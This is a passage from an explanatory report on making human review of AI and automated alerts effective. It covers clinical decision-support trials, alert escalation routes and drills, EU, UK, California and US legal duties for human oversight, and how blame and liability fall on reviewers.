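The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Independent physicians, who didn't know which visits had used AI, rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% fewer in the following seven weeks. For diagnostic errors, the reduction rose from 6% to 16%. Penda made its changes together and over time, so nobody can tell which of them worked, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

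A visit left in red is not always a mistake. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment warning stayed red, and in 34% of those where it was green. A clinic that forced the left-in-red rate to zero would therefore pressure some clinicians to follow wrong advice. The support also didn't work for everyone, as the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates improved at first and then slipped back.

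Penda's safety reports include the case of an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died in the first month. The software had produced several red warnings that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues don't know whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably and the software did not record acknowledgements. Before the first live case, any organisation that installs such a system should make sure that it displays warnings reliably and records when clinicians acknowledge them.

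OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for that study and took part in the analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial in the same network, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. It had other funding, though OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool is unlikely to have a large benefit but may have a small one.

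An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully and 57.3% partly, and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, and say that uneven use may have weakened its effect. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it. One way to test it would be to give every clinician the tool and coach only half of them.

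### Money that follows a forecast

Humanitarian agencies face a slower version of the nurse's problem. Forecasters may see a flood coming days ahead, but donors have traditionally released money only after seeing the damage. With forecast-based finance, the donor, the government and the aid agencies agree beforehand on a forecast level, a sum and a plan. When the forecast passes that level, the money is released without a new decision.

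In 2020, a United Nations scheme for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh used two forecast thresholds. Agencies got ready when a forecast up to 15 days ahead gave more than a 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed a one-in-five-year flood for three days. The UN's emergency fund released money when a forecast up to five days ahead showed the water rising more than 0.85 metres above the official danger level at one gauging station. The forecast passed the first threshold on 4 July and the second on 11 July, and the fund released about $5.2 million.

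Part of it went to poor households as cash, 4,500 taka (about $53) each. Pople and colleagues (2021) found that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not. The comparison was not randomised, and it does not measure how much more the early cash helped than the same amount would have a month later.

The first level allows for acting in vain, since a well-calibrated 50% forecast will be wrong about half the time. At that stage the agencies spend only on preparation, such as checking lists of recipients. At the second level they risk the larger sum, but they use a shorter-range and more reliable forecast.

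How much an agency loses by acting on a false alarm depends on what it buys. Suppose a $53 cash payment to a poor family does $100 worth of good if a flood comes and $35 if it doesn't, because the family can use the money either way. The agency gains $47 when the forecast is right and loses $18 when it is wrong, so the payment is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 28% (18 ÷ (18 + 47)). If the agency instead spends the $53 on evacuation boats that do the same good in a flood but none otherwise, it loses $53 when the forecast is wrong, and the chance has to exceed 53%. The agency can therefore act on a weaker, earlier forecast if it chooses an action that is useful even without a flood.

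The partners should also agree beforehand how many false alarms they expect. Otherwise, the first payment without a flood will look like a failure, and the donor may demand a say in the next one. A trigger can also miss people, since one gauging station may not show a flood on a smaller river. The agencies therefore still need a way to ask for money when the trigger isn't met.

Hospitals can use the same arrangement for steps that do little harm. Kaiser's 8% threshold triggers a nurse's review without any debate over whether the patient needs one, and a doctor decides on treatment.

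### The right to stop work

Some industries give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt an operation that looks dangerous. United States rules for offshore oil and gas require companies to let anyone stop work when danger is imminent, "without fear of reprisal". Everyone else must comply at once, and work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides the danger has passed.

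A written right to stop work is often not enough. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout killed 11 people in April 2010, the drilling company Transocean had told its crews that anyone could call a halt. The crew had accepted a harmless explanation for a pressure test that in fact showed a leak, much as the staff at Marshall explained away their alarms. People don't stop work over a danger they don't believe in. Fear also mattered on the rig. The national commission that investigated the disaster cited a survey from the month before, in which 46% of crew members felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

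Workers also have reasons to hesitate before stopping work. A halt holds up everyone nearby, and the person who called it has to explain why. If the halt prevents an accident, nobody can prove that it was necessary. A 2018 paper by Weber and colleagues takes its title from a remark about this pressure: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done."

There is little evidence on remedies, and the closest experiments come from simulated surgery. Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave practising anaesthetists a workshop on speaking up, then put them in a simulated operation where colleagues made poor decisions. There was no statistically significant increase in how often they challenged those decisions compared with anaesthetists who had not yet had the workshop.

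Changing the senior person's behaviour had a much larger effect in a trial by Salazar and colleagues (2014). Fifty-five medical students each assisted a surgeon in a simulation. The surgeon encouraged some to speak up and discouraged the others, then deliberately made an error. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged ones. The result suggests training supervisors before everyone else, although students meeting a surgeon for the first time may respond differently from experienced rig workers.

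Managers can also make it easier to call a halt. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord that calls a team leader. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section. The worker is asking for help, which is easier than stopping a factory. A control room could likewise let any operator pause a restart for ten minutes without giving a reason. A supervisor would then have to approve going ahead. At Marshall, the night operator who felt that something was wrong might have used a right like that.

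Managers can check whether workers use their right to halt work. A site with no halts in a year may be very safe, or its workers may be afraid to call one. An investigator can compare the number of halts with the number of near misses where a halt would have been justified. Thanking people for halts that turn out to be unnecessary takes little effort, and it shows the rest of the crew how they will be treated if they call one.

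### Building and drilling a route

An organisation can build a route for one warning at a time, starting with the one whose delays do the most harm.

1. Write down the action the warning calls for and the latest time at which it still helps. Work backwards from that time to set the deadlines.
2. Follow several real warnings from the screen to the action, and time each handover. Include the informal steps, such as the nurse who waits until a certain doctor is in a better mood.
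3. Remove handovers. If the person who sees the warning can safely take the first step, give them a standing authorisation for it.
4. For every remaining step, name a role, and have the shift's roster show who fills it and on what number. Choose a backup whom the same emergency won't tie up.
5. Give the caller a short script with the finding, the action needed and the deadline. Require the person called to accept, give an instruction or refuse with a reason, and record which.
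6. Decide what happens if nobody replies. The last entry must be an action, not another phone number.
7. Send cancellations to everyone who received the warning, so that nobody acts on a dead alert as the principal did at Kenwood.

The sixth step sets the default action for when no one answers. In the hypothetical ward's table, the nurse in charge sends someone in person if even the emergency team doesn't answer. In a control room where stopping is safe, the default can be simpler. If no one with authority replies within ten minutes, the operator shuts the line down and leaves it down.

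The software should time the deadlines and place the next call itself, because a nurse who is busy with a sick patient will lose track. It should also keep the warning open until someone records an action. A read receipt shouldn't close the warning, because a doctor can read the message without acting on it.

A drill should test the route when it is most likely to fail, such as at night or during a change of shift. The organiser sends a test warning without notice and asks the first person on the list not to answer. Staff go through every step except the treatment. The organiser records when each person got the message, what they understood and when someone was ready to act. Some drills should use a false warning that a quick check would expose, to test whether staff can also use the route to stop an action. If a real emergency occurs, the organiser ends the drill at once.

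Even if a route works in all 20 drills, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, and it takes about 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Few wards will run that many drills, so they should add the times from real warnings. They should also count the serious warnings that got no action before the deadline, as Penda counted visits left in red, and read a sample of them each month to see whether the nurse never called, the doctor never answered, or somebody answered and had a good reason to wait.

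## Legal duties and blame

A nurse who acts on an alert, or a doctor who decides to wait, may later have to defend that choice to a manager, a regulator or a court. Regulators increasingly require organisations to appoint someone who can correct the machine, and that person is the easiest to blame after an accident. An organisation can therefore meet a legal duty by appointing a reviewer who takes the blame for harm they had no means of preventing.

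### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps diagnose disease. Some fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, sets out what the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to do:

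- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for an auditor who needs to collect rare errors, so a hospital should consider keeping the logs longer where privacy law allows.

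The AI Act makes the provider responsible for making people aware of automation bias, although the bias arises when the deployer uses the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that a provider can design the screen and write the instructions but can't control a reviewer's workload or fatigue. The paper argues that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. That is a plausible reading of Article 26, but the article doesn't mention automation bias.

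A provider could also treat a warning in the manual as enough to meet the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also warn that a provider worried about automation bias could make reviewers so suspicious that they reject good advice. The Act names only over-reliance, but an auditor has to measure under-reliance too.

Proving in court that automation bias caused a decision is hard, because a reviewer who approved a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without the system's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including time stamps. If a log shows 200 approvals at about four seconds each, and each file takes two minutes to read, an expert can conclude that the reviewer was not reading the files.

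Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a provider promises that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is evidence of unfairness, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The reviewer has to judge whether to intervene. Non-discrimination law, not the provider's 80% rule, determines whether the result was lawful.

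### When the duties apply

The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July, before the original deadline of 2 August. The new deadlines depend on what the system is for.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, marking exams, deciding on benefits or triaging emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
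| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in aircraft equipment | Not directly, because the EU sets the requirements through its aviation law |
| AI used only for military purposes | Never, because the Act excludes it |

Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain systems that public authorities use.

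Organisations also lack official standards that explain in detail how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that compliance requires more than a warning label.

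The duty to train staff in AI already applies, but the 2026 law weakened it. According to White & Case, organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

### When a human reviewer counts

Data protection law already applies to many of these decisions, including those made with older software. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but people usually still have a right to have a person step in.

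An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who signs whatever the computer produces. Under the European regulators' test, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant credit. Article 22 may therefore apply even if a bank employee nominally makes the final decision.

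*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU is considering changes to the GDPR, and White & Case described those changes as still under negotiation after the AI amendments took effect.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). Draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). Many organisations may lack such involvement. The ICO worked with more than 30 employers, who often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*).

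In an earlier statement, the same regulator said reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). Neither of the two AI Act articles includes this condition.

#### California

California's privacy regulator has the most specific definition. Its rules on automated decision-making apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, and businesses already using the technology for these must comply by 1 January 2027. A business counts as having human involvement only if the person:

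1. knows how to interpret and use the technology's output
2. reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
3. has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the person meets all three conditions, the technology does not count as automated decision-making under the rules, and the business doesn't have to offer the otherwise required notices and opt-outs. That gives businesses a good reason to employ real reviewers, but also a reason to describe token reviewers as real. The second condition is the most useful to auditors, because they can check in a log whether the reviewer opened anything besides the machine's output.

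#### Urgent medical advice in the United States

Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let doctors independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, does not extend this exemption to software for time-critical decisions. A doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

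The software on the hypothetical ward, which warns that a patient is getting worse, would therefore very probably count as a medical device in the United States. The FDA's approach is sensible because when the doctor can't realistically check the advice, someone has to examine the software before it reaches the ward. But FDA clearance doesn't give the nurse time or permission to act, and the FDA often bases it on similarity to an earlier product rather than on a trial of whether patients did better.

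The January revision also loosened the rules for less urgent advice. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A hospital that buys such software can't assume that the FDA has tested it.

### An override that existed on paper

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm (not modern AI) to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers were the designated human supervisors and could change a person's category. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in about 0.6% of cases.

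*TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains why the override was of little use. Advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change a category. The screen made it hard to judge whether the result suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

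Suppose a job centre today used similar software, trained its advisers and gave them a written right to override it. The file would contain the training certificates, a job description granting that authority and a picture of the override button. An inspector who read only the file could mark every requirement in Articles 14 and 26(2) as met. But an adviser who sees 70 people in a seven-hour day has six minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes and the manager questions every override at the monthly meeting, the adviser has formal but not usable authority.

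A lawyer could reply that this arrangement breaks the law, because the adviser lacks "necessary support" and the oversight isn't effective. That is probably right, but the inspector couldn't tell from the file alone. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organisational chart is enough to prove oversight.

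The EDPS adopts four conditions for human oversight from earlier research. Overseers need the means to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. An employer can easily distort those intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated data matching to demand money back from welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but managers set targets for how many went out, and many employees processed them without proper review.

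The EDPS also reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow a fair AI system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer can therefore have the time, training and authority to correct a biased system and still choose not to because the bias suits the employer.

### Turning the rules into checks

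An auditor needs to watch the arrangement in use as well as read its documents. The checks below combine the legal requirements with the EDPS's conditions. The EDPS's paper is not legal interpretation, so an organisation that fails a check, such as one about time, has not necessarily broken the law.

| Requirement | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system and automation bias (AI Act, Article 14) | Ask reviewers for two kinds of case in which it fails, then give them test cases with planted errors | Staff can define automation bias but miss the errors |
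| Interpreting the output (Article 14, California) | Show a reviewer a score and ask what it means and what should happen next | Two reviewers give different answers |
| Authority to change the decision (Article 26, GDPR, California) | Trace the last 20 overrides to their outcome | A manager reversed them, or there were none to trace |
| Considering other evidence (GDPR, California) | Compare the log of opened files with the decisions | Reviewers open only the machine's summary |
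| Time for review (EDPS) | Time a careful review and compare it with the time per case on a busy day | The careful review takes longer |
| Freedom from punishment (EDPS) | Ask reviewers privately what happened to the last colleague whose override proved wrong | Reviewers fear overrides more than approvals |
| Stopping the system (Article 14) | Ask the person on duty at night to stop it in a drill | Only the supplier or a daytime manager can do it |
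| Competence and training (Article 26) | Pick a past shift at random and compare its roster with the training records | A trained person's name is on the chart, but someone else did the work |

A lack of overrides is a warning sign of automation bias, but not proof of it. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers kept the software's risk rating 95% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they agreed too often.

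### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, argued that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person is blamed despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

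One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved conventional automation. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it was closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had received power to stay open, not its position. They then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. The operators made a mistake, but the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

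The idea is harder to apply when the person was clearly at fault. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. As the EDPS recounts, the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Her job was to watch the road, and she could have braked.

But Uber had made choices that left little protection if the driver looked away. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly identify her or predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the safety operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and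 received three years' probation.

An operator in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault, but their share of the blame exceeds their share of control. Before a system goes live, an auditor can take each serious failure the designers expect and ask who would be named in the accident report. The auditor can then write down what that person could have seen and done, and how many seconds they would have had. If that person could not have prevented the harm, the organisation needs to change the system or give responsibility to someone who could.

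### How mock jurors judge doctors

Doctors who work with AI have to guess how a jury would judge their choices. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and the patient had suffered harm. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

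| What the mock jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and how rarely it misses one | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and how often its findings are false | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who rejected a correct AI finding did worse than one who had no AI, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave little protection, and the small differences in the second row could be due to chance. Doctors therefore risk more by ignoring an AI's warning than they gain when it agrees with them.

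Information about false alarms removed the extra blame in the bleed case. In the cancer case, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance. A hospital that measures how often its alerts are false can therefore use the figures in court as well as on the ward. Without these figures, jurors may assume that a warning that proved right looked convincing at the time.

How a doctor uses the AI may also affect blame. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2026), about three quarters of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, with the AI's finding already on it. Only about half did so when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the finding. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice may therefore offer some legal protection, even where it does little to reduce automation bias.

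Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied treatment instead of diagnosis in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were less exposed to liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

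These experiments measure first reactions to short stories. Real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and many lawsuits settle before a trial. In every story, the doctor's choice also harmed the patient. Bernstein's first experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who believed a false AI finding and sent a healthy patient for surgery. A doctor who followed every warning to avoid blame could make that mistake.

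### Advice that changes what people fear

AI advice gives a doctor information about the patient, but it also changes what happens to the doctor if things go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. People may treat a recommendation as the default and be reluctant to depart from it, perhaps because doing so could trigger an audit. They then follow it more than its information justifies.

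Take the ward, where a missed patient counts as 9 units of harm and a needless treatment as 1, so treatment is worthwhile above a 10% chance of deterioration. Suppose that a doctor expects 3 extra units of personal trouble after any mistake made against the AI's advice:

- If the AI recommends treatment, a miss now counts as 12, and the doctor treats above about 8% (1 ÷ 13).
- If the AI recommends waiting, a needless treatment now counts as 4, and the doctor treats only above about 31% (4 ÷ 13).

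After considering everything, including the AI's advice, a doctor may correctly put a patient's risk at 20%, which is high enough that the patient should get treatment. But if the AI recommended waiting, the doctor will wait too.

In a log, following AI advice out of fear of blame could look exactly like automation bias. To tell them apart, an auditor can ask staff to estimate the risk as well as choose an action. If their estimates are sound but they follow the advice more often than those estimates justify, fear of blame is a likely cause. The auditor can also run an anonymous exercise that has no consequences for the participants. A doctor who overrides the AI there but not on the ward is probably worried about the consequences.

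McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the software should sometimes withhold its recommendation. On the ward, it could recommend waiting only when the risk is very low and show the readings without advice when the case is uncertain, so that the doctor would have no recommendation to defy. Staff may take the lack of advice as reassurance, so the screen should state that the software has no recommendation. Withholding advice also loses any useful information it contained.

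### Sharing the blame more fairly

#### Protecting good-faith decisions

An organisation can promise not to punish people for reasonable mistakes. European aviation law calls this a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international aviation safety group, describes what happened when Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001. The number of reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year of the scheme. This shows that people report more when they feel safe, but the figures don't measure whether they make better decisions.

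The protection has to cover both people who follow the machine and people who override it. A simpler rule, under which a doctor who follows an approved AI can't be liable, would make following the AI the safe choice for the doctor even when the patient's chart contradicts it. In the example above, that rule would have the same effect as increasing the 3 units of extra trouble.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives people time to regain control of a self-driving car before holding them responsible for its driving. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for the way it drives, and the company behind the system will be responsible. If the car prompts the person to take over, the immunity lasts through a set transition period. An organisation could apply the same principle to a reviewer who has just received an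 alert.

#### Making suppliers and employers pay

Shared liability gives each party a reason to fix what it controls. Suppose a fault in an AI system could cause €1 million of harm. The supplier could reduce the chance of this by ten percentage points for €50,000, and the hospital could reduce it by another five for €15,000. Both repairs are worthwhile, because they prevent an average of €100,000 and €50,000 of harm. If the hospital has to pay for all the harm, the supplier saves nothing by making its repair. If the supplier pays 60% and the hospital 40%, the supplier's repair saves it an average of €60,000 and the hospital's saves it €20,000, so each saves more than its repair costs.

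The hospital could also pay the supplier to fix the fault, but only if the hospital knows about it. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (2024), Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain over contract terms that shift liability onto the hospital. An auditor should read those terms, because a hospital may have agreed to pay for faults that only the supplier can find.

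The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves some of the cost to suppliers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer owes the victim no less if someone else, such as a human reviewer, contributed to the harm.

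A reviewer can face disciplinary action even when someone else is liable for compensation. For example, a hospital may compensate the patient while the nurse loses a job or a licence. The hospital's disciplinary policy therefore matters to the reviewer as much as its insurance does.

#### Recording reasons

A short note made at the time can protect someone whose reasonable decision turned out badly. For example, "Overrode sepsis alert: breathing 16 by hand, sensor loose, will check again at 03:00" records what the nurse knew before anyone knew the outcome. Such notes also help the hospital find faults in the software.

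Many systems ask for an explanation only when someone rejects the advice. This gives staff another reason to agree, since they can do so with one click instead of writing a paragraph. The hospital should limit explanations to one line, ask for them on a random sample of approvals too, and tell staff who will read them. If managers use them mainly to find someone to discipline, nurses will soon learn to write as little as possible or to choose whichever reason attracts the fewest questions.

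### Would protection make people careless?

People who know they won't face consequences may take less care, which is a serious concern because liability is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. The evidence from medicine is mixed, and most of it concerns decisions made without AI.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule that prevented active-duty members of the US military, but not their families, from suing over treatment in military hospitals. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less intensive hospital care, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of the extra care doctors give under the threat of lawsuits therefore seems to do patients little good.

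In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable complications in hospitals became more common after several American states capped damages in malpractice cases. The caps reduced the pressure on hospitals as well as on individual doctors, so the hospitals may have spent less on safety.

Both findings are compatible with protecting the individual and keeping the organisation liable. The hospital would still lose money when patients come to harm, so it would have a reason to train staff, fix alarms and dismiss anyone who is reckless. A nurse who looked at the patient and recorded a sound reason for ignoring an alert would be protected even if the decision proved wrong, but one who ignored it without looking would not. No experiment has tested this combination for people who review AI advice, and a hospital that adopts it should measure whether errors of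 either kind increase.

Staff also have to believe that managers will honour the protection from discipline. A hospital can write this protection into the standing authorisation itself, so that the document that lets a nurse give fluid also states that the nurse won't be disciplined for doing so within its limits. To test whether managers keep to it, an auditor can compare how they treated the people involved in the last ten needless actions and the last ten harmful delays. If managers questioned everyone who acted needlessly and nobody who waited too long, nurses have good reason to wait, even if the written policy protects them when they act.
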